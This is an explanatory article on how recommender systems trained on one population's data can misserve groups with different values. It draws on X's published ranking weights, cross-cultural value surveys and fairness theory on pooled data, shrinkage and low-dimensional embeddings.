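# How recommender systems trained on one population's data affect groups whose values differ

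## How a recommender learns from its users, and how another population's values get in

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, such as social network posts, videos, songs, or products in a shop. It learns what to choose from records of what people did with earlier items, and often from paid workers' judgments of those items. The people who produced these records and judgments are the system's training population. The people it serves may be quite different and may hold different values. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) defines values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life".

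The affected group, here called the target group, can be a nation, a language community, a religious or ethnic minority, or an age group. It may have supplied little or none of the training data. A value mismatch is the gap between the values that the system's output favours and those that the group holds.

### One post's path through a feed

X, formerly Twitter, offers the most detailed public example. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), it is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommender, but researchers in the article thought the material too limited to explain how the platform behaves. X has since released more. On 13 August 2026, it published the numbers its ranking formula uses, as Antipov reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026).

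Suppose a woman in Chennai writes a post in Tamil, and a Tamil speaker in Toronto who does not follow her opens X. According to the description X (2026) published with its code, the software first gathers candidate posts from a store of recent posts by accounts the reader follows and from a search across what X calls a "global corpus". The Chennai post can enter only through the search. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the reader has already seen, and posts from accounts the reader has blocked or muted.

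Next comes the prediction of engagement, meaning recorded reactions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent looking. For each candidate, a model called Phoenix estimates the probability that this particular reader will take each of a list of actions. The list includes hostile ones, such as muting the author or reporting the post. A further step combines the estimates into one number:

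Final score = Σᵢ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Here P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability of action i, and wᵢ is the weight X gives that action. A weighted sum of this kind is the ranking objective, the quantity a recommender tries to maximise. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of X's newer code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. With those weights and some invented probabilities, two posts might compare like this:

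| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: contribution | Post B: probability | Post B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.200 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.023 | 0.0002 | −0.047 |
| Score | | | 0.077 | | 0.173 |

Post B scores much higher, though the reader is less than half as likely to like it and twice as likely to report it. The weights multiply predictions about one reader, not counts of past reactions, so the claim that "one report cancels 468 likes", which circulated after the release, is wrong. The weights also change often. According to the commentator Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 about four months later, and the weight on a like is now 0.708.

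After adding up each post's score, the software makes several adjustments. In the version *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes, it multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75, so the Chennai post loses a quarter of its score. It also marks down repeated posts by one author and replaces posts that are too similar to each other. It then picks the fifty highest-ranked posts, and about thirty-five of them reach the reader.

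The spare fifteen exist because moderation comes last and can remove posts. Visibility rules can let a post through, hide it behind a warning or drop it, and a post by someone the reader doesn't follow faces 26 more checks than a post by someone they do. Other platforms rely more on demotion, which leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people, and its effects can be disproportionate. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan simulated a post spreading from person to person. Cutting each user's chance of seeing the post by 10 per cent had little effect, but cutting it by 20 per cent reduced the post's reach tenfold.

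### Users and posts as points in space

The predictions rest on collaborative filtering, an old method that predicts what a user will like from the behaviour of users with similar histories. Amazon's early version amounted to "customers who bought this also bought that", and it needed only purchase records, with no descriptions of the products.

A later refinement, matrix factorization, came out of a contest that Netflix opened in 2006 with 100 million film ratings. Narayanan explains it with a toy example in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A table has users down the side, videos along the top and reactions in the cells. Each video is funny, informative or both, and each user likes one quality or both. Two numbers, one for each quality, can then describe each user and each video. Multiplying the user's numbers by the video's matching numbers and adding the results gives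 the reaction. A user who likes only funny videos is (1, 0), and a video that is both funny and informative is (1, 1), so the reaction is 1×1 + 0×1 = 1, a thumbs-up. For a user who likes both qualities, the same video scores 2, a heart.

The algorithm starts with only the reactions and finds numbers that would reproduce them. It can then fill in the empty cells, which in practice are nearly all of them. Real systems use hundreds or thousands of numbers per user and per item, and none is labelled "funny" or anything else. Engineers call each list a vector, or an embedding, and picture it as a point in space, with users near the items they are likely to engage with. The search that might fetch the Chennai post uses these vectors. One network turns the Toronto reader's history into a vector, another turns each post into one, and the software retrieves the posts whose vectors give the largest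 product with the reader's.

Those coordinates depend on whose reactions fill the table. They will capture a distinction that shapes millions of reactions, but may miss one that matters only to a small community. Formal work on pooled data makes this tendency precise. Personalisation works against it. Netflix never asks its users about race, yet some Black users noticed that it showed them film thumbnails featuring minor Black characters. Viewing histories alone had been enough for the system to infer something close to race. With enough records from a group's members, a system can therefore pick the group out and treat it differently, even though it learned from everyone at once.

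### Why companies pool their data

A pooled model is a single model trained on data from all populations, while a group-specific model is trained only on data from the group it serves. The main reason to pool is that data on some users and groups is scarce. Behaviour is the most useful signal, and heavy users produce a lot of it. Narayanan estimates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day leaves over half a million records in four years. A new user has left none, so the system has to rely mostly on traits such as her language and location, and on the behaviour of people who share them. Small markets have a similar problem, because a model trained only on their records would have far fewer examples of every kind of item. Stray and colleagues note that even in large systems, the models that sort items by topic tend to work well for popular topics and often poorly for less popular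 ones.

X describes one ranking model and a worldwide pool of candidate posts, but does not break down the records behind the model by country. A recommender can also fill a new user's feed without relying on strangers. X's code includes a setting, off by default, that would multiply the scores of strangers' posts by 0.00001 for brand-new users, so they would see almost only posts from accounts they had chosen to follow.

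### Four ways in

Narayanan examined Twitter's first code release in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and argued that data matter much more than code. Two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two with the same algorithm and different data. Pooled behaviour records are therefore the obvious place to look for another population's influence. For example, when a Portuguese speaker in Maputo opens a new account, a system that relies on language will fill her first feed with what Brazilians tend to click on, because most Portuguese speakers live in Brazil. Her own clicks soon accumulate, but only on items the feed offered her, and these clicks also become training data. This creates a feedback loop, in which recommendations shape the behaviour that trains the next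 recommendations.

The ranking objective is a separate matter because people choose it. They decide which reactions count and how much, usually with one population's habits in mind, but the same reaction can mean different things in different groups. Stray and colleagues give the example that if older people read more slowly, a system that treats viewing time as a sign of satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied they are. More and better data from older readers would not fix this, since the system may already predict their viewing time accurately. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) suggests that choosing engagement as the goal itself favours individualistic values.

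Moderation models bring in the judgments of another group of people. Paid raters mark sample posts as hateful, obscene or acceptable, and a model learns to label posts across the whole platform the same way. Stray and colleagues warn that the instructions and the raters' own judgments can introduce bias, that raters often disagree, and that many of the categories are politically contested. Suppose young members of an ethnic minority greet each other with a word that outsiders know only as a slur. If outsiders did the labelling, the model will score the greeting as abuse. Because a demoted post gets few reactions, the behaviour records will show little evidence of the error.

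The available content also matters, because a recommender can only rank what exists. A Wolof-speaking teenager in Dakar who likes videos about exams may get mostly French ones made in France, simply because there are more of them. Language models now write some of this content, in the style of the text they were trained on, and they also label it. X's Grok model labels posts that seem to fish for replies, according to Mick, and the platform's automatic spam labels include one for gibberish, which a model trained on little Wolof could plausibly misapply. Mick also reports, however, that X now tests new posts from smaller accounts by showing them only to people who read the post's language, which should reduce the competition that posts in small languages face.

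These routes need different fixes. A company that retrains its ranking model on a target group's own records addresses the problem of pooled behaviour, but it may keep the old weights, moderation labels and catalogue.

### Clicks, preferences and values

Behaviour is what a person does, a preference is what they would choose on reflection from the options at hand, and a value is what they hold important across situations. A man may watch a video of a street fight to the end, say afterwards that he would rather have watched the football, and believe all along that it is wrong to treat someone's humiliation as entertainment. The recommender usually records only that he watched the video to the end.

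Stray and colleagues list several reasons why people's behaviour differs from their preferences, including cognitive biases, missing information, coercion and lowered expectations. Lowered expectations are especially relevant to small groups, because people who have never had much in their own language or from their own community may click contentedly on what there is. A model that predicts those clicks correctly will look successful.

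Replies are the clearest example of the problem. X's published list of predicted actions has a single entry for replying, so an angry reply and a friendly one raise a post's score alike. Petrova's *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (2026) describes research in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that found X's feed favours posts that conflict with users' own values. The researchers suspect this happens because people reply to posts they dislike. X counts blocks, mutes and reports against a post, but someone who stays to argue may do none of these. According to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), X's former head of product has said that the company changed the algorithm after the study and cut such content by an order of magnitude.

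Platforms can also ask users directly. Facebook has surveyed users on whether particular posts were worth their time, and companies commonly train a model on such answers to predict how everyone else would have responded. Wording sways the answers, people give replies that reflect well on them, and demographic groups respond differently to the same question, so a model of survey answers can apply one population's habits to another, just as a model of clicks can. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets the engagement algorithm picked for them. In the study, ranking tweets by users' stated preferences reduced angry and partisan content but may have strengthened echo chambers.

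All 715 participants in the study of X's feed were users in the United States, a group well represented in the platform's data. An engagement-driven feed can evidently conflict with the values of such a group. A study that finds a conflict between a feed and the values of another nation or a minority has therefore not yet shown that another population's data caused it. To show that, the study would need to compare how well the feed serves that group with how well it serves the people it learned from, or compare the feed with one trained on the group's own data.

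## Surveys of how much groups' values differ

Either comparison requires a measure of the group's values that does not come from its clicks, and the usual one is a survey. Large international surveys have asked people about their values for decades. They provide most of the evidence that groups' values differ, and show how much two members of the same group can differ.

### Schwartz's circle of values

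Much of this research uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His paper *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994) distinguishes ten types of value by the goal each serves: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence means care for the people one knows, while universalism extends that care to strangers and nature. The types form a circle in which adjacent types, such as achievement and power, are easy to pursue together and opposite types conflict. For example, a daughter who turns down the husband her parents chose acts on self-direction and against conformity and tradition.

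*The perception of family city and country values is often biased* (Hanel, 2018) describes a circle of values with two main contrasts. Conformity, security and tradition are opposed to self-direction and stimulation, and achievement and power, which promote the self, are opposed to benevolence and universalism. Findings from more than 70 countries support this structure.

Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the same circle into 19 narrower values in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*. They split security, for example, into personal safety and the stability of society. This distinction matters when comparing groups because two groups may both rate security highly while one is concerned about burglary and the other about civil war.

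The questionnaires that go with the theory mostly ask about values without naming them. A typical item in the Portrait Values Questionnaire describes someone who thinks it is important to have new ideas and do things in their own original way. Respondents rate how much this person is like them on a six-point scale.

Some people, and some populations, agree with almost every item on a questionnaire, so researchers usually subtract each respondent's average score from their individual scores. Someone who rates tradition 4 and averages 3.5 then gets the same adjusted score, +0.5, as someone who rates it 3 and averages 2.5. The adjusted scores show the order of each person's priorities, which is what the theory is about.

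The correction assumes that the circle has the same shape everywhere, but its shape may vary. Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz concluded in 2011 that the circle "fits somewhat less well in less developed societies". Strack and Dobewall disputed the word "somewhat" and reanalysed 98 European Social Survey samples from 33 countries, separating the tendency to agree from the two main contrasts between values. Where the fit is poor, a score for tradition may measure something slightly different from what it measures elsewhere.

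Translation raises a similar worry, since a word like "loyalty" may bring different behaviour to mind in different countries. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* tested this by collecting the examples that people in several countries spontaneously gave for each value. Most examples varied more within countries than between them, and participants could match most examples from another country to the right value. Many of the differences between countries were related to local circumstances.

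The World Values Survey covers beliefs and habits as well as values. Every few years, researchers give the same questionnaire to nationally representative samples in dozens of countries. Respondents rate how important family is in their lives, choosing from four answers that range from "very important" to "not at all important". They also choose which aim should come first for their country: keeping order, giving people more say, fighting rising prices or protecting free speech. Other questions are about habits, such as how often respondents attend religious services. Two countries can therefore be far apart on the survey as a whole because their beliefs and habits differ, even if their values are fairly close.

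### Variation within and between countries

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three datasets that each measured values differently. The first came from 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, who answered an older questionnaire by Schwartz. The second came from representative samples totaling 42,359 people in 19 European countries, who answered the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The third came from 84,887 World Values Survey respondents in 62 countries.

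"Whence Differences in Value Priorities?" (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. People nearly everywhere rated values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence as highly important. Only conformity values appeared to be shared within countries and to differ between them.

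Students and teachers are hardly typical of their countries, but the other two data sets used representative samples. Fischer and Schwartz also ruled out two other explanations, response style and the reference-group effect. In the reference-group effect, people judge themselves against their neighbours. A fairly devout woman in a very devout country may report that religion matters little to her, which would hide a real difference between countries.

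Researchers often measure how much groups differ by splitting the total variance in people's answers into variance between country averages and variance among individuals within each country. In published estimates for values, differences between countries or language groups account for under a tenth to about a fifth of the total.

Nationality is a weak guide to what an individual values. Suppose a tenth of the variance in scores lies between countries and scores follow a bell curve. Suppose also that one country's average is a standard deviation above the mean of all country averages, and another's is a standard deviation below it. A random person from the higher country will outscore a random person from the lower one about 68 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent if the countries were identical.

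But the same gap has larger effects at the extremes. Suppose one person in ten in the lower-scoring country holds the value strongly enough to find a certain kind of video offensive. In the higher-scoring country, more than one in four would. A platform with one rule for both countries might find complaints tolerable in the first and face widespread anger in the second, even though most people in the two countries have similar scores.

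Averages over many questions can also hide large gaps on a few. *A New Way to Look at the Data* compared groups on 22 variables, dividing people by gender, age, education, income, country and religious denomination. The answers of two groups overlapped by 93 per cent on average. Similarity was lower between countries than between groups of other kinds, and it was lowest for moral attitudes to personal and sexual matters. If that pattern holds for a platform's users, a value mismatch is more likely over posts about divorce or abortion than over posts about looking after one's parents.

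Greenfield (2013), replying to a later article by Schwartz, accepted that values vary more within countries than between them but doubted that this was a permanent fact about culture. Greenfield's theory is that values change as societies develop communications technology and formal education, which should increase differences within countries and reduce differences between them. The data behind Fischer and Schwartz's result are now more than fifteen years old, so if Greenfield is right, treating a country as a single target group is even less accurate today.

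So a company that adjusted its recommender to the average values of Indonesians would still serve many of them badly. Country averages are more useful for deciding where to look for a problem, especially on the few subjects where they differ widely.

### A distance borrowed from population genetics

Psychologists have run most of their experiments on Americans and need to know how well the results might apply to other populations. *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology* (Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues, 2020) introduces a measure for this purpose. The measure also gives a rough idea of how much a recommender system trained on Americans' data would have to adapt to serve other populations.

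Older measures compare national averages, which can mislead. Geert Hofstede, who surveyed IBM staff around the world between 1967 and 1973, created a widely used scale of individualism on which Brazil scores 38 and Turkey 37. Yet Brazilians vary much more in their beliefs and values than Turks do. Muthukrishna and colleagues wanted to compare whole distributions of answers, so they turned to the fixation index, a statistic that geneticists use to measure how much two populations differ in their gene variants. They treated each survey question as a place on the genome and each answer as a variant. For one question:

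F_ST = (H_T − H_g) / H_T

H_T is the chance that two people drawn at random from both populations combined give different answers to a question, and H_g is the same chance for two people from the same population. If both populations answer in the same proportions, the two chances are equal and the distance is 0. If everyone in one population says yes and everyone in the other says no, H_g is 0 and the distance is 1. The overall cultural distance is the average across questions. The formula again compares variation between groups with total variation, but for two populations at a time.

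For example, suppose two populations are the same size, and a third of the first and two-thirds of the second say that a job is necessary to develop one's talents. Two people picked at random from the same population disagree with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.444. The combined population is evenly split, so two people picked at random from it disagree with probability 0.5. The distance between the two populations is (0.5 − 0.444) / 0.5, or about 0.11.

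Muthukrishna and colleagues applied the measure to 170,247 World Values Survey respondents in 80 countries, interviewed between 2005 and 2014. Some of the results are:

| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Singapore | 0.038 | 0.124 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| Brazil | 0.072 | 0.159 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.106 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
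| Norway | 0.124 | 0.206 |
| Nigeria | 0.130 | 0.222 |
| China | 0.150 | – |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

On a yes-or-no question that splits the combined population evenly, the distance is the square of the gap between the two countries' shares of yes answers, so a distance of 0.2 does not mean twice the gap of 0.1. China's distance of 0.150 from the United States would result if 69 per cent of one country and 31 per cent of the other said yes. Egypt is the farthest from the United States of all the countries measured, and its distance of 0.234 corresponds to about 74 per cent and 26 per cent.

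Western countries are not always closer to the United States than non-Western ones. Singapore is closer than Britain, and Japan is closer than Norway. Countries at similar distances from the United States can also be far from each other. Sweden (0.115) and Colombia (0.102) are 0.261 apart, which is farther than either is from China. Users outside the United States therefore do not all share the same neglected values.

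Users in the same country do not all share the same values either. Muthukrishna and colleagues also compared regions that had at least 100 respondents. The average cultural distance between regions was 0.11 in India, 0.09 in the European Union, 0.05 in China and only 0.01 in the United States. On average, two Indian regions are farther apart than India as a whole is from the United States (0.093). A model retrained on Indian data alone could therefore still serve some Indians poorly, because it would mostly reflect the best-represented regions. This problem would be smaller between American regions, though Americans could still differ widely by religion, ethnicity or class.

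Response styles are a problem here too, because people in some countries avoid the ends of a scale. Muthukrishna and colleagues merged "very important" with "rather important", and did the same at the other end, so that only opposite answers count as different. But this makes two countries look identical when they hold the same opinion, one mildly and the other strongly. The choice of questions is also open to dispute, but when the researchers dropped half of them at random, the distances from the United States still correlated at 0.95 with the original ones.

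Survey answers can also differ from what people do. Muthukrishna and colleagues compared their survey-based distances between countries with records of behaviour. Countries farther from the United States had fewer voluntary blood donations (a correlation of −0.50) and returned fewer wallets that researchers had dropped (−0.53 for wallets without money). Their diplomats in New York, who were immune from fines, left more parking tickets unpaid (0.40). The survey distances are evidently related to behaviour, but wealth could account for some of these correlations. The correlations are also between countries, so they do not show that individuals act on the values they report. Distance from China predicted these behaviours much less well, which could mean that Americans are unusual, or that Western researchers have mostly studied behaviour in which Westerners stand out.

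### From questionnaires to concrete situations

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examines whose values a language model should reflect in a given culture. Its data set, Re³Culture, records how the same people answered abstract questionnaires and made particular decisions. It covers more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

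Participants first completed the Portrait Values Questionnaire and a Hofstede questionnaire. Each then chose a topic, such as family or work, and listed three to five principles that people in their culture follow, in order of importance. The next step was a concrete question, which participants could answer only if they rated it at least 4 out of 5 for importance, cultural distinctiveness and realism. They ranked the values relevant to the question, wrote an answer and listed responses they would consider inappropriate. They did all this twice, once giving their own views and once giving what they believed their community expected. The two sets of answers were similar but not identical. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that ask a few cultural experts to speak for everyone, especially as Hanel found that people's ideas of their country's values are often biased.

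To compare groups, Yao and colleagues scored each of Schwartz's ten values from 0 to 5, subtracted each person's average and took the mean gap between groups across the ten values. This gap averaged 0.354 between cultures and 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture. Random subsets of a culture's participants, some as small as a fifth of the total, gave results close to those of the full sample. Participants from another culture, or from only one demographic group within the same culture, gave a worse estimate. Testing a Korean feed on Japanese users would therefore be a poor way to learn whether it suits Koreans' values, and testing it only on Koreans in their twenties might be little better.

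The second figure probably overstates the differences within cultures, because averages for small groups vary more by chance, which widens the gaps between them. The participants were also not a random sample. Yao and colleagues recruited through local annotation companies because the usual academic platforms had only dozens of people in China and Singapore, and they accepted only people with some familiarity with language models. They aimed to cover each culture's main subgroups rather than match the census.

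Asking language models to play members of each culture would have been much cheaper, but the simulated people varied less than the real ones and resembled adults under 45 more closely than older people. In Singapore, they matched the Chinese, Indian and Malay participants better than they matched smaller groups such as Eurasians. A company that used such simulations to check whether its feed suits a minority could therefore overlook that minority.

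The questionnaires poorly predicted how the same people would rank values in a concrete situation. Yao and colleagues took pairs of values where a participant had ranked one above the other for a particular question, and checked whether the questionnaire gave the same order. It did about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some of the mismatch is measurement error, since participants named only about three values per answer and a language model sorted these into Schwartz's ten types. But participants' priorities also changed with the subject. They gave conformity more weight than self-direction in matters of law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153, as shares of all the weight they gave to values), but gave self-direction far more weight than conformity in choices about their own lives (0.361 against 0.115).

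A recommender therefore cannot determine from a group's questionnaire profile which posts will suit that group. The same person may want deference to authority in a video about tax evasion and resent it in one about choosing a career. To find out whether a feed conflicts with a group's values, one has to ask about the subjects the feed covers. The relevant subjects also differ between countries. Singaporeans chose questions about religion and politics more often than participants in the other three countries, while the Chinese participants tended to choose questions about family and social life.

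People with different priorities can also give the same answer. Yao and colleagues asked whether neighbours should press residents to set their air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave, or leave the choice to them. Two Singaporeans gave almost the same answer, that it should remain a personal choice. One's top priority was educating people with facts, followed by using resources wisely. The other's was people's freedom to choose their own lives, followed by keeping participation voluntary. A Singaporean and a Chinese participant both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation, but the Singaporean was concerned about accuracy and the Chinese participant about public safety and social order.

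Yao and colleagues looked for pairs like these and do not say how common they are, but a system that learns from reactions could recommend the wrong posts to people in such pairs. Suppose the two Singaporeans both like a post against neighbourhood pressure. Collaborative filtering would treat them as similar and might show both an attack on energy-saving campaigns, which the first would probably dislike.

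Values may have little influence on people's choices, even when they choose directly between two alternatives. Yao and colleagues analysed conversations about values or controversial subjects from PRISM, an earlier collection in which people compared language models' responses and explained their preferences. People mentioned agreement with their values in 11.4 per cent of the explanations, helpfulness in 55.7 per cent and factual content in 29.5 per cent. They did not mention values steadily more often as the two responses grew further apart in the values they expressed.

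## Why pooled data favours the majority in theory

Suppose a platform carries two types of post, X and Y. Nine-tenths of its users belong to group A and the rest to group B. A's members engage with half of the X posts they see and 30 per cent of the Y posts. B's members engage with 10 per cent of X posts and 60 per cent of Y posts. The pooled rates, averaged over all users, are:

X: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46

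Y: 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.33

A system that has only these two numbers will show everyone X and get 0.46 engagements per post. Showing X to group A and Y to group B would produce 0.51. The difference of 0.05 comes entirely from group B, whose members engage with one post in ten instead of six.

Ling and Ziani (2026) proved in *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* that this loss never goes away if a recommender ignores all information about the current user, unless the best list for the whole population is also the best for every group. A choice that does not depend on the user can do no better than the best single list, so the system loses the same amount on every recommendation, however much it has learned. The theorem describes a first visit better than a regular user's feed, because it assumes the system also ignores the user's history.

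### How quickly a user's own history takes over

Once a user has a history, the system can combine it with the pooled rate. One simple formula is:

Estimate = (n × own rate + 20 × pooled rate) / (n + 20)

Here n is the number of posts of that type the user has seen, and the pooled rate counts for as much as 20 of her own reactions. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each person's estimate towards the average. For a B user whose reactions match her group's rates exactly, the estimates are:

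| Posts seen of each type | Estimate for X | Estimate for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.460 | 0.330 |
| 5 | 0.388 | 0.384 |
| 6 | 0.377 | 0.392 |
| 20 | 0.280 | 0.465 |
| 100 | 0.160 | 0.555 |

X still ranks first after five posts of each type, and the order flips at the sixth.

The figures in the table apply if she sees both types equally often, but a system that follows its own estimates will show her only X for as long as X leads. Her estimate for Y then stays at the pooled 0.33, and X's estimate has to fall below that before the system switches to Y, which takes twelve X posts instead of six. She sees twelve posts before Y overtakes X in both cases, but she would engage with about four of them if the types were mixed and only about one if they were all X.

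The ranking may never flip if the system shows only X. Suppose B's members engaged with 40 per cent of X posts, which would make the pooled rate for X 0.49. A system that showed both types equally would rank Y first after seventeen posts of each. If it showed only X, its estimate for X would fall towards 0.4, still well above its estimate of 0.33 for Y, and it would never detect that she prefers Y. The algorithms that Ling and Ziani study avoid this by adding a bonus to the score of any item they have rarely shown.

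### Better on average, worse for the minority

Shrinkage is popular because it makes a system more accurate overall. Suppose every user has seen three posts of each type and reacted at random according to their group's rates. A system that uses only those reactions, and breaks ties at random, ranks the right type first for 69 per cent of A users and 91 per cent of B users, or 71 per cent of everyone. With shrinkage, it is right for 99.7 per cent of A users and 16 per cent of B users, or 91 per cent of everyone. A company that tracks only the overall figure will see a large improvement.

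To catch such cases, a company has to compare errors between groups. Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, proposed four ways of doing so. All start from the average prediction for each item in each group, minus the group's average true rating. Value unfairness is the difference between the two groups' errors, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. Absolute unfairness compares only the sizes of the errors. Underestimation unfairness and overestimation unfairness each count errors in one direction. The final score is the average over all items. For new users, whose predictions are simply the pooled rates, the example gives:

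| | X | Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error for group A | −0.04 | +0.03 | |
| Error for group B | +0.36 | −0.27 | |
| Value unfairness | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Absolute unfairness | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Underestimation unfairness | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.155 |
| Overestimation unfairness | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.195 |

Demographic parity, an older test, measures only whether both groups get the same predictions on average. The system passes here because the two groups' predictions are identical. Which of the four measures matters most depends on the setting. Underestimation matters more if a gifted student might never hear of a course she would excel in, and overestimation matters more if each bad suggestion wastes a lot of the user's time.

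Yao and Huang also simulated 400 students rating 300 courses. In some runs, most of the women did not enjoy science and most of the men did. In others, students were more likely to rate some kinds of course than others, much as a B user who sees only X never reacts to Y. Both imbalances made the errors more unequal between women and men, and the two together had the largest effect, even though every simulated rating was honest. Penalising value unfairness during training cut it from 0.649 to 0.245. On real film ratings, the same penalty cut it only from 0.234 to 0.223. The penalty did not reduce overall accuracy in either case.

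### When badly served users leave

In these examples, the groups keep their sizes. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens when people give up on a system that serves them badly. In each round, a model trains on the current users' data so as to minimise its average error. Some users then leave, more of them where the error is high, and newcomers arrive:

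Users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers

Suppose 900 A users and 100 B users join the platform every month, everyone sees only X, and the share of users who stay each month equals the engagement rate. Group A levels off at 900 / (1 − 0.5) = 1,800 users and group B at 100 / (1 − 0.1) = 111, so B's share of users falls from 10 per cent to 5.8 per cent. The pooled rates are now 0.477 for X and 0.317 for Y, and a new B user needs to see seven posts of each type, up from six, before Y overtakes X. If B users had seen only Y, their group would have levelled off at 250.

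Hashimoto and colleagues use the term representation disparity for a low average error that hides a high error for some group. They proved that it can develop even between groups that start out equal. In their simplest example, a model has to pick one number when half the users want −1 and half want 1. Each user's error is the squared distance from the number they want, so picking 0 gives everyone an error of 1. If users stay with probability e^(−error), each group keeps 37 per cent of its members each round, and the two groups remain equal in size.

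But this balance is unstable. If one group reaches 51 per cent, the number with the lowest average error becomes 0.02. The larger group's error falls to 0.96 and the smaller group's rises to 1.04, so the larger group's share grows to 51.1 per cent in the next round. This continues until the model serves only one group.

The proof treats the group sizes as a dynamical system to determine whether a small disturbance to their balance grows or dies away. It grows if a change in the mix of users affects the groups' errors by more than a threshold, which depends on how readily users leave. In this example the effect is 4 and the threshold is about 3.4, so the disturbance grows. If the error is the plain distance instead of its square, the balance is unstable whatever rule determines when users leave.

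The theorem covers any model that minimises average error, and it applies to recommenders only by analogy. It assumes that improving the fit for one group worsens it for the other. A recommender that personalises well can show different users different items, which removes much of this conflict. People may also stay on a platform that serves them badly because their friends are there.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the idea on software that suggests the next word as people type. They trained models on different mixtures of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, and had online workers copy out tweets in one dialect or the other. The workers rated the software and said whether they would keep using it, and the researchers used these answers to set the error and departure rates in a simulation. They then compared ordinary training with a method that gives extra weight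 to the examples a model handles worst, which requires no knowledge of who belongs to which group. The second method raised the share of African-American English users who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85, while the other users did slightly worse. The departures were hypothetical, and the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they were typing.

### Too few numbers to describe a user

If the lists of numbers that matrix factorization gives users and items are too short, group B can lose out even when the system has unlimited records. Suppose the system keeps one number per user and one per type of post. The numbers that give the smallest squared error over all users predict these rates:

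| | True rate for X | Predicted | True rate for Y | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Group B | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

The predictions are nearly right for group A but in the wrong order for group B. More data would not change these predictions, but adding a second number for each user and each type would let the model fit both groups exactly.

In *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, Ohsaka and Togashi (2023) note that a system with one number per user can produce only two rankings, the order of popularity and its reverse. They prove that with d numbers per user and n items, the number of possible rankings of the top K items is at most the smaller of n^K and n^(2d). In their tests on films, songs and consumer reviews, models with fewer numbers per user recommended more of the items that were already popular.

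Real systems use much longer lists of numbers, but they must also describe far more than two tastes. Training uses the available numbers for whatever reduces the total error most. *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative* (2023) analyses principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing such tables, and proves for a simplified case that the most important components lack information about less popular items. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses how similar compression affects users and reaches the same negative conclusion about recommendations for minorities.

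A different problem affects people who like both their own group's content and the mainstream. *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (Guo, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a recommender can show a user every combination of items she might like. It proves that if each user has a single vector, as in ordinary matrix factorization, some pairs of items may never appear together at the top of anyone's list, even though each item can reach the top by itself.

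A recommender can be unable to give any user a particular pair of items as her top two, even when each item would come first for some user. This happens with four items whose vectors are (2, 4), (−2, 2), (−3, −1) and (3, −3), where no user can get the first and third together at the top. Their vectors add up to (−1, 3), which is also 0.6 times the sum for items 1 and 2, plus 0.2 times the sum for items 2 and 3, plus 0.2 times the sum for items 3 and 4. For any user, the combined score of items 1 and 3 is therefore a weighted average of the combined scores of those three pairs, so at least one of the three always scores as high or higher.

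The system handles a pair of interests badly when few people have both. If most users dislike a minority's music, the system places that music far from everything else, so no single point is close to both the music and, say, popular cookery videos. Guo and colleagues simulated 20,000 users, a fifth of whom liked one minority topic and one mainstream topic equally. A standard model filled over 99 per cent of these users' top two places with the minority topic, compared with about 45 per cent if it had followed their true tastes.

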